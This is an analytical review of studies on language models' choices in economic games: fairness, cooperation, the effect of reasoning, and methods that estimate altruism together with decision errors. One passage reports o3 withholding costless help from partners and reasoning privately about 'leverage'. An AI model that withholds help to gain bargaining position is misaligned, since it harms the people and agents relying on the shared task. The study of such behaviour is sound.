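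Copying published averages cannot explain all the generosity, because several models gave nearly half in the dictator game, where people give about 28%. It also cannot explain why Llama 3.3 70B offered 92%. Based on the models' explanations, Araujo and Uhlig think that copying plays little or no role. But a model can reproduce a familiar number without mentioning its source, and some of the explanations did use terms from game theory. Araujo and Uhlig also suggest that models may be more generous to people because of findings from human experiments, which is a form of recall.

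In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers shifted models towards sadness or disgust, and most then refused more ultimatum offers, as people in those moods do. The paper suggests that this may be because training data often describe the game and its emotional effects. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises a similar objection about coordination games, that models may recognize the game and predict its outcome.

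Changing the rules of a familiar game can help show whether a model is recalling the game or reasoning about its payoffs. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) added a third turn to the ultimatum game, so that the second player can make the final offer and the first player must accept or refuse it. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning but did not fully adapt its strategy to the extra turn.

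Another test would be to change the payoffs. Suppose the responder receives $6 if it refuses, while the proposer still gets nothing. A selfish proposer who understands the rules must offer at least $6 out of $10, so a model that still offers $4 or $5 is probably repeating an answer from the familiar game.

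## How language models cooperate in social dilemmas, with and without reasoning

Generous offers are hard to interpret because players may make them out of fear of refusal, but this fear cannot explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game. But most experiments with language models repeat these games, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate before the last round.

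### Similar in most games, different in social dilemmas

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models play 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and stated how many rounds there would be. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

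The models differed much less elsewhere, with coordination rates between 62 and 85% and a competitiveness index between 0.28 and 0.38. This suggests an argument against noise as the cause of cooperation. If a model reliably picks the better option in an auction but cooperates in most rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, low precision is a poor explanation for the cooperation, because it should also make the model's bidding unreliable.

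The argument needs evidence that the models play those other games well, and similar scores don't show that. Models may share the same errors, as many did in Foster's matching pennies experiment, and in a game with two options, coin flips would match another player's choice half the time. One of the five games behind the score for strategic depth also seems to be misdescribed. Each player requests $11 to $20, and both receive what they asked for only if the requests total $20 or less, but the lowest possible total is $22.

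The models' reactions to other players are better evidence. The table shows how often five models cooperated overall, after the other player cooperated, after the other player defected, and in the last two of ten rounds.

| Model | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
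| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In the standard version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating by mistake therefore loses a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A selfish player that made payoff-sensitive errors, and expected the other player to repeat its last move, would cooperate more often after the other player defected. Opus 4.6 instead cooperated much more often after the other player cooperated.

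Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). Affonso knows of no strategy that fits this pattern, but selfish play with errors does. In three of his four prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating loses fewer points against a defector than against a cooperator, so a selfish player who makes fewer errors when more points are at stake would cooperate more often after a defection. In the standard version, the logit rule with λ = 1 per point predicts cooperation rates of 27% after a defection and 12% after cooperation.

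A fixed altruism weight doesn't fit Opus either. In the standard version, an altruist cooperates with a defector if its weight is above 0.2, but with a cooperator only if its weight is above 0.4. Either inequality aversion with β above 0.4 or reciprocity would produce cooperation only with cooperators. A selfish player that hopes to keep its partner cooperating would behave similarly, at least until the last round.

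Cooperation rates differ partly because the models faced different opponents. Affonso tested the most expensive models only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the cheaper models also played one another. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5's had cooperated in 50%. Haiku itself cooperated in 39.8% of rounds overall. If it had met Opus's mix of opponents and reacted to them as it did to its own, its cooperation after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%. That would close almost half of its gap with Opus, although a model's own behavior also affects how its opponents play. Differences in opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it defected almost every time even after the other player had cooperated.

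### The final round

In the last round, cooperating can no longer influence what the other player does, so a selfish player defects. It can work this out by comparing the payoffs of that single round, without backward induction.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round 9 and in none of its 61 games in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also fell to zero. A selfish player who made no errors would cooperate for nine rounds and then defect against tit-for-tat, one of the fixed strategies, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. This earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for always defecting. Gemini's earlier cooperation is therefore poor evidence of either error or concern for others.

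Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 56 to 59% of their games. According to Affonso, the usual figure for people is 10 to 20%. Together, the three models cooperated in 134 of 233 final rounds (58%), whereas selfish players who make errors would cooperate in at most 50%. Some of these games were against opponents that had just defected, with whom Claude models rarely cooperated, so their rate with cooperative opponents was probably well above 58%.

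Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning in round 10. He also acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these games. They may have just copied the other player's last move without checking whether the game was about to end. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 played round 10 much as they played round 9, which fits both a stable concern for cooperators and a habit of copying them. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round, so at least that model responded to the end of the game.

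A developer's newer models don't always cooperate less than its older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If cooperation were a mistake that better models make less often, the increase for Gemini would be surprising. But a selfish model may also cooperate more as it gets better at planning ahead, so the overall cooperation rate is less informative than the rate in the final round.

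### A repeated game that never repeats

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó for six language models. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. In the finite games, the players knew whether they would play one, two or four rounds together. In the others, a die roll after each round decided whether the same pair would continue, with a chance of 0, 50 or 75%.

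When the chance of continuing is zero, the match always ends after one round, so the game has the same payoffs as the one-round finite game. Dal Bó's participants cooperated about equally often in the two games, 9% of the time with the die and 10% without it. The language models cooperated 33% of the time with the die and 16% without it.

| Model | One round, no die | Die, 0% chance of continuing | Die, 50% | Die, 75% |
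|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| o1 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |

The two Claude models account for the whole difference. The other four averaged about 9% in both versions. Each model made only 32 choices in each one-round condition, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 37.5% to 100%.

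Kindness alone cannot explain the difference either, because neither player's payoffs changed. An altruist who put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff would have cooperated equally often in both versions. Zheng and colleagues think the models reacted to wording about future interaction, even when no future interaction was possible. Their sample prompt, from the 75% version, repeats that participants will interact "until a 4 appears".

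The wording might also have led the Claude models to expect more cooperation from the other player, which would matter if they were inequality-averse or reciprocal. An experimenter could test this by asking the models what they expect the other player to choose. The experimenter could also ask how likely a second round is, and a wrong answer would show that the models had misread the prompt.

The versions with a real chance of continuing can test whether players plan selfishly. Suppose each player threatens to defect forever after a single defection. If the chance of continuing is δ, cooperating throughout earns 65/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting at once earns 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much only if δ is at least 35/65, or about 54%, so selfish players can sustain cooperation at 75% but not at 50%. People cooperated more at 75% than at 50% (38% against 27%),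 but the models' average stayed at about 38%, so their cooperation did not follow the value of future rounds to a selfish player.

Another way to control for misreading is to make cooperation the selfish choice, as Palfrey and Prisbrey did with people. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time, while the older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did so less reliably. In the last round of the 20-round prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others defected. Since these models could follow the payoffs of a closely related game, simple misreading is a less likely reason for the difference.

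### Reasoning as a test of error

If reasoning makes choices more precise, it should remove cooperation that comes from error but not cooperation that serves the model's objective.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a one-shot public goods game to test how reasoning affects cooperation. Each of four players could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. Contributing left the player 50 points worse off and each of the others 50 points better off. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 runs. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. Most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

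The initial 96% cooperation rate is too high to be explained by a selfish player's random errors. If the cooperation was a mistake, it was a systematic one, such as a habit of choosing whatever looks cooperative, which reasoning might well break.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models with and without built-in reasoning, using 100 runs per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would receive 200.

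| Model | Dictator gift | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

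In every pair of models, the reasoning version cooperated less, though Claude's cooperation barely fell. DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, so reasoning isn't necessary for defection.

The other results are hard to explain if the reasoning models are selfish players who have stopped making mistakes. All four still gave away more than a quarter of their points as dictators, even though keeping everything is the easiest selfish choice to find. DeepSeek-R1's gifts stayed close to 28 points, whereas a selfish dictator who makes random errors should most often give nothing. In the ultimatum game, the minimum offer R1 would accept averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for V3. Although R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, it gave up 6 points in each of 100 runs to punish a player who had taken points from someone else.

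Beliefs about what the partner will do could explain these choices. An inequality-averse player that expects its partner to defect will also defect, because giving away its 100 points would leave it with nothing and the partner with 300. The same player may give to a passive recipient who starts with nothing. The gifts could also come from recalling human results, since 28% is the average gift in human dictator games. R1 gave nothing in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, where the prompt stated that the minimum offer would earn the most, so its gifts depend heavily on the instructions.

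When o1 played ten rounds in mixed groups, it earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less. But groups of four o1 models ended with an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. o1 contributed more over time when its partners were GPT-4o, so it was not following a fixed rule of defecting.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every player had 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which allowed members to reward or punish each other. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members.

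| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 15 or more | Choices of 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |

Models marketed for reasoning contributed less than the others, but within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort. The o3-mini comparison is more relevant to whether departures from payoff-maximizing play are errors, because it varies the amount of reasoning within one model. At high effort, contributions of about half also gave way to more extreme choices, both high and low. The evidence is thin, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort. Punishment also gave selfish players a reason to contribute,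 and at medium effort o3-mini always chose the group that allowed punishment.

Affonso's data include three larger comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without and 26.5% with. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). Reasoning raised the scores for strategic depth in all three pairs, so it improved play in some games without removing cooperation. However, the models without a thinking mode also wrote some reasoning before they answered, which makes the contrast weaker than in Li and Shirado's first experiment.

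### What else reasoning can change

A fall in cooperation would show that cooperation had been an error only if reasoning changed nothing else, and comparisons between different models cannot guarantee that. o1 had additional training that GPT-4o did not, which may have changed its objective as well as its ability to pursue one. De Melo and colleagues give the same warning about their older and newer models, which differ in training data, size and safety training as well as reasoning. Comparing one model at different stages of training is a more direct way to find such changes.

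Reasoning can lead the same model to adopt a goal that the prompt left open. Li and Shirado told GPT-4o the rules but not what to aim for. In one five-step run, the model's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Game theory textbooks usually assume that players maximize their own payoffs, so a model analyzing a game may adopt that assumption from its training text. It would then defect because it was treating the game as a textbook problem, whatever it would otherwise have preferred.

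Reasoning can also cause models to mistakenly play a repeated game as if it had only one turn. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models in repeated games often calculated the payoffs of a single turn and defected, which earned them less in the long run.

Some reasoning models also treat a shared task as a negotiation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents on tasks where they could help others without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 withheld help, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". A selfish agent would have no reason to withhold help in these tasks unless it expected something in return. GPT-4.1 mini also performed badly but rarely wrote about withholding anything, and the study attributes its failures to lack of competence.

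Models' beliefs about the other player also affect whether they cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. A selfish player can have good reason to do this. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, if the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating earns 3s points on average and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating earns more when s is above about 71%. Reasoning could therefore increase cooperation between copies of a model even if neither copy cares about the other.

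The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They told the models to aim for long-term rewards and to reason before each choice. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell when the models could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% to 21% as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline.

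Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including three absent from the training examples. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

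The same model can cooperate much more in one experiment than in another. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 20% of Affonso's rounds but contributed 94% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and it was among the most consistent cooperators in Liu and colleagues' study. The opponents, instructions and possible punishments differed, so the model may still have a stable objective, but we cannot infer one from a single cooperation rate.

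Like the explanations for ultimatum offers, a model's reasoning is not a reliable guide to why it made a choice. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that one model, GLM 5.3, treated a certain type of partner differently without clearly mentioning that partner's identity in its reasoning.

A stronger test would vary the benefit to others separately from the cost to the model, as Goeree and colleagues did with people, and repeat this with different amounts of reasoning. If cooperation comes from errors by a selfish model, more reasoning should reduce it at every level of benefit. If it comes from concern for others, more reasoning should make cooperation depend more strongly on how much others gain.

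## Estimating objectives and errors together from language models' choices

An economist can fit a formula to a language model's choices and report how altruistic or how precise the model is. If the formula includes only one of these, the estimate of it will also reflect the effects of the other. Several studies of language models have this problem, and a method published in October 2026 is designed to avoid it by estimating objectives and errors together.

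### Inequality aversion without errors

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's α and β from ultimatum games. They first tested whether nine models could calculate both players' payoffs. The six that passed played both roles, answering each question 100 times at a temperature of 1.

To estimate α, Ross and colleagues found the smallest offer s that a model accepted more than half the time. For a pool of P dollars, they set

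α = s / (P − 2s).

This is the refusal threshold from the section on other-regarding objectives, solved for α. Llama 2 13B refused every offer, so its α was too large to plot. But an inequality-averse responder always accepts an even split, so no value of α explains a model that refuses everything. The model may have misunderstood the decision or tended to refuse regardless of the offer. The fit had no error term, so it could only attribute the refusals to extreme inequality aversion.

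The estimate of β has a more basic problem. Ross and colleagues set β to one minus the average share the model offered. The table applies their formula to three of their models and to three selfish proposers from earlier sections.

| Proposer | Average offer | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| Selfish, both players with λ = 0.2 | 41% | 0.59 |
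| Selfish, both players with λ = 1 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Selfish, no errors, offers $1 of $10 | 10% | 0.90 |

This formula assigns the strongest dislike of being ahead to the proposer who offers least. Ross and colleagues took it from Blanco and colleagues, who used it for a choice between £20 for oneself and an equal payment to both players. In that choice, asking for a higher equal payment shows less dislike of being ahead, which is not true of making a higher ultimatum offer.

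A corrected formula would still have to separate β from the risk of refusal, which also raises offers. It would need an error term too, because the estimates of β use only average offers. The standard deviation of offers from the same pool was 21% of the pool for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% for GPT-4.

The models in this study are now several generations old, and newer work has also changed the method. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates errors together with the objective. It also cites work by Thomas Cook and colleagues that estimates inequality aversion from dictator-style choices, which fear of refusal cannot influence.

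### Precision without concern for others

Pechon-Elkins and Chun instead estimated λ while assuming that models cared only about their own points. One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting on a cooperator). The players didn't know it would last 15 rounds. Counting only real answers, models cooperated in about 89 to 95% of rounds. Yet the estimated λ was zero for all six models with usable data.

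A λ of zero would produce cooperation in only half the rounds. The utility formula included the player's own points and a small allowance for future rounds, and it favored defection overall. Any positive λ would have predicted even less cooperation, so zero was the closest fit.

Assuming a different objective greatly changes the estimate. Suppose a player puts a weight of one half on the other player's points and expects the other to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 2.5, and a λ of 4.4 produces 90% cooperation. Under this objective, choices that looked random before look fairly precise. The fit left out concern for others, and it also left out the possibility that a selfish player who doesn't know when the game will end has reason to keep its partner cooperating.

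In a second game, players could bluff about a number they had drawn. GPT-4o mini had the highest λ (1.11) and bluffed least, 11% of the time when its number was low. But the utility formula used to estimate λ took its payoffs from an earlier description of the game, not from what the models had been told. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. λ shows how closely a model's choices follow the assumed formula, which may not be what the model was pursuing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore warn that their λ is not a structural rationality parameter.

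Their first version also reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 Thinking in the prisoner's dilemma. In 78% of rounds, the model used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. The estimate mostly reflected how the software handled empty answers, so they withdrew it.

Other researchers estimate how deeply models reason. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite work by Jingru Jia and colleagues, who fitted a variant of quantal response to 22 models in 13 one-shot games. Abels and colleagues cite a study by Jiannan Xu and colleagues of what models assume about their opponents' reasoning. Concern for others can also bias these estimates of depth. Defection is dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a fit that allows only selfish objectives has to classify a model that deliberately cooperates as not reasoning at all.

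### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. It has one set of parameters for what a player values and another for how the player turns those values into choices.

The first set defines a utility function. Let X be the player's own total earnings, Y the partner's, and E an environmental outcome that the game reports separately and never adds to anyone's earnings. Utility is

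U = (1/10) × {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE}.

Here a is the altruism weight used throughout, m is the weight on money, q is the weight on the gap between the two players, and e is the weight on the environment. The player dislikes inequality if q is positive and likes it if q is negative. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round, sets the unit.

The weights must satisfy m + |q| + e = 1. Without this condition, doubling all three weights and halving λ would leave every choice probability the same, so the data could not determine the scale of the weights or λ. The condition still allows any rate of exchange between outcomes. If m is 0.5 and e is 0.25, for example, one environmental unit is worth half a token.

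The gap term has the same weight whether the player is ahead or behind, so there are no separate α and β. But the weight on the partner's payoff can still differ between the two cases. When e is zero and the weights are rescaled so that money counts fully, it is a + q/m when the player is ahead and a − q/m when the player is behind. If a is 0.4 and q/m is 0.2, these weights are 0.6 and 0.2, which would fit GPT-4o's even gifts and its willingness to accept $1.

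The second set has five parameters:

- Precision, λ, is the same quantity as in the logit rule, measured here per ten tokens of utility.
- The discount factor, δ, is the weight on gains and losses in later rounds. At δ = 1 they count as much as immediate ones.
- The planning parameter, ω, is the probability that the player considers only the current round in a particular decision.
- The repetition parameter, b, makes the player more likely to repeat its last action if it is positive and more likely to switch if it is negative.
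- The lapse rate, ε, is the probability that the player picks an action completely at random.

The calculation starts by giving each action two values. The full-planning value is the expected change in utility in this round plus δ times the value of the best play afterwards. The one-step value is the change in this round alone. For each kind of planning, the probability of an action is proportional to

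exp(λ × value + b × repeat),

where "repeat" is 1 for the player's previous action and 0 for the others. If p_full and p_one are the resulting probabilities and there are K actions, the probability of choosing a particular action is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full + ωp_one] + ε/K.

For example, suppose a selfish player has two rounds left in a public goods game and can contribute either nothing or all 10 tokens. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's previous choice. Contributing 10 now costs the player 4 tokens, but it makes the partner contribute 10 next round, which gives the player 8. With δ = 1, contributing therefore has a full-planning value 4 tokens higher than keeping everything, but a one-step value 4 tokens lower.

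If λ is 5 per ten tokens, the player contributes 88% of the time when it plans fully and 12% when it considers only one round. If it considers only one round in a quarter of its decisions, it contributes 69% of the time overall. A lapse rate of 0.1 lowers this to 67%.

In the last round, contributing loses 4 tokens under both kinds of planning, and the player would contribute 16% of the time. This rises to 29% if it contributed in the first round and b is 1. The probability of contributing in both rounds is then 0.67 × 0.29, or about 20%, even though the player puts no value on the partner's earnings.

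That product is the likelihood of the two choices. The fit multiplies the probabilities of all the model's choices in the same way, so parameter values that make the observed choices more probable have a higher likelihood. Abels and colleagues multiply this likelihood by a prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data are taken into account. They then draw many sets of parameters in proportion to the result. If low altruism and short planning explain a choice equally well, both appear among the draws, and the estimate of altruism is more uncertain as a result.

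### Three games with a partner who follows known rules

Abels and colleagues used three games, each lasting one to five rounds. A language model played with a scripted partner, and in each round both received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

The first was a public goods game like the one in the example. The contributor's and partner's returns each varied from 0.525 to 0.975 between scenarios. In the last round, an altruist with no other concerns contributes if its weight a exceeds a threshold that depends on these returns. If both players' earnings count at face value, the threshold ranges from 0.025 to 0.475, so varying the returns helps to estimate a player's weight. Contributions helped the environment in some scenarios and harmed it in others, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment.

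The second was a collective-risk game. If total contributions fell short of a target, both players risked losing part of the tokens they had kept, so contributing could be selfish. If the partner's contribution leaves the total 5 tokens short of the target and a shortfall brings a 90% chance of losing everything, contributing the 5 is the selfish choice. It isn't if the chance is 30%, because the expected loss is only 3 tokens.

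In the third game, players put effort into extracting a shared resource. The return on each unit of effort fell as total effort rose, and the resource collapsed if the stock got too low. A selfish player therefore had reason to limit its effort somewhat.

The partner followed a fixed rule, which might be to always choose the same number, copy the model's last choice, punish low contributions for one round, make up a shortfall, or extract less as the stock fell. The prompt included the rule, and the fit used it to calculate the value of each action. If the model understood and believed the rule, this removes much of the uncertainty about beliefs that makes ultimatum offers hard to interpret.

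Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied in length, starting gap between the players, rate of return and environmental stakes. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B played 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once, at a temperature of 0.6. Repeating scenarios helps to estimate precision and lapses, and varying them helps to distinguish between the things a player might value.

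The same models also completed 15 elicitation tasks, in which they chose directly between outcomes and no other player acted. Ten were established tests, including dictator choices and budgets of the kind Andreoni and Miller used, and five were new. In the social tasks, the model chose how much it and a passive recipient received. In the environmental tasks, it could pay to support an environmental cause or to cancel emission permits. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these choices. They kept only precision and lapses from the second set of parameters, because a single choice involves no planning.

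### Generous answers and selfish play

When not told what to value, all three models looked much more concerned for others in the tasks than in the games. Their choices in the tasks implied an altruism weight of about one half, meaning that they valued a token about equally whoever received it. In every game, the estimated weight was close to zero.

This difference strongly affects play. If both players' earnings count at face value and the environment isn't affected, a player with a weight of one half contributes everything in the last round of every version of the public goods game, because each token contributed raises the players' total earnings. A player with a weight near zero keeps almost everything.

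Estimated concern for the environment also fell, from a high level in the tasks to a lower one in every game, and it was close to zero for all three models in the resource game. The weight on inequality was near zero in both the tasks and the games.

Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from the tasks to predict last-round choices in the games. Planning cannot matter in the last round, so poor planning would not explain a wrong prediction. All three models earned more for themselves in all three games than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little.

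Partners did better in the other two games, but this is weak evidence of altruism, because preventing a collective loss protects both players and holding back from an overused resource raises a player's own return.

The models may have chosen so differently because they treated the partner as a program with no use for tokens, since the games specified exactly how it would respond. People also contributed less when they played with computers in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. Describing the same scripted partner as a person in some prompts and as a program in others would test this explanation. The amount of reasoning may also have differed. The models completed the tasks at low reasoning effort, but the study does not give the setting for the games. In Li and Shirado's experiments, more reasoning reduced cooperation.

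The game prompts described the public goods and collective-risk decisions as contributions to a community, which if anything should have encouraged giving, so the wording cannot explain the selfish play.

### Whether the fit can find altruism

An estimate near zero would mean little if the method could not detect altruism in these games. Abels and colleagues tested the method by giving the models 24 personas, which are descriptions of what to value, such as only other people's earnings or only the environment. For 23 of them, the researchers could compare the estimates with target weights. The table shows average estimates across models and personas with the same target.

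| Weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | −1 (wants a larger gap) | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality | 1 (wants a smaller gap) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

When the instructions asked for altruism, the models' choices in the games clearly showed it. The near-zero estimates for models without instructions are therefore unlikely to result from games that cannot reveal altruism or a formula that cannot express it. The tasks also passed this check, which matters because the prior for a averages one half, so tasks with no information about altruism would still have given an estimate of about one half.

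The method was worse at telling moderate weights apart. Target weights on money of one third and one half produced almost the same average estimate in the games. When models were instructed to care only about the environment, their estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game.

A language model may follow its instructions imperfectly, so we can't tell from these gaps how much of the error comes from the estimation. Testing the estimation on simulated players with known weights and error rates would measure that directly. Abels and colleagues don't report such a test.

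### Predicting new choices

Abels and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on scenarios left out of the fit. They divided the scenarios into four groups, keeping all repetitions of a scenario in the same group, then fitted the model to three groups and predicted choices in the fourth. They compared the full model with four restricted versions.

| Objective | Errors |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the persona's targets | Almost none |
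| Fixed at the persona's targets | All five parameters estimated |
| Fixed at the persona's targets | Only precision estimated |
| Estimated | Almost none |

The full model generally predicted better than each of these versions. Its advantage over the second is the most informative because both could adjust for errors, so the improvement came from estimating the objective. Some departures from the personas were therefore systematic and carried over to new scenarios.

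The fourth version shows that leaving out errors makes the predictions worse, but it is easy to outperform. It sets λ at 10,000, so a selfish player would almost never choose an action that pays one token less than the best one. A single such choice therefore brings a very large penalty when the score depends on the probabilities of the observed choices. The full model also predicted a larger share of choices correctly, a measure that doesn't have this problem.

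These comparisons don't show how much discounting, repetition and lapses each contribute, because the researchers did not remove them one at a time from the full model. They also don't include a selfish objective with all five kinds of error. For models without a persona, including one would show directly whether concern for others improves prediction once errors have their own parameters.

Abels and colleagues next used all the parameters estimated in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with those for a player who pursued the persona's target weights almost without error. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as often as this baseline. They did slightly worse for Qwen when predicting the resource game, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the resource game. Parameters from the collective-risk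 game transferred best.

They were less reliable at predicting the resulting earnings and environmental outcomes. In every transfer from the resource game to the public goods game, the targets with almost no errors did better on that measure.

In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, inequality aversion often failed to transfer between games for individual people. The language models did better on this test, but those results come from models with personas, and each game's prompt repeated the description of what to value. The results show that a model can follow one instruction fairly consistently across three games, but they provide less evidence that a model has a stable objective when nobody gives it one.

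### What the estimates assume

The priors favor precise players who plan ahead. The prior median of λ is about 30 per ten tokens, at which a selfish player choosing between two options picks the one that pays one token more 95% of the time. The prior probability that λ is below 5, the value in the worked example, is less than 0.01%. Each fit to a game used up to 1,400 plays, so the data can outweigh the prior if the choices clearly show imprecision.

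When the choices are less clear, this prior can make errors look like concern for others. For example, a player who divides a fixed sum at random may be selfish and imprecise, or precise and equally concerned with both payoffs. The prior favors the second explanation. Choices in which the total varies can distinguish these explanations, because a precise player who values both payoffs equally always takes the larger total, while a selfish, imprecise player often doesn't. Refitting the model with a prior that allows low precision would show whether the altruism found in the tasks depends on the original prior.

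The form of the utility function is also an assumption. It has no term for reciprocity or warm glow, so if a model rewards a partner for contributing, the fit must attribute this to planning, repetition or one of the weights. It also cannot represent a direct response to wording. Abels and colleagues used one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they cannot say whether the estimates would change with the wording, as one model's risk aversion did in Buchanan and Foster's tests.

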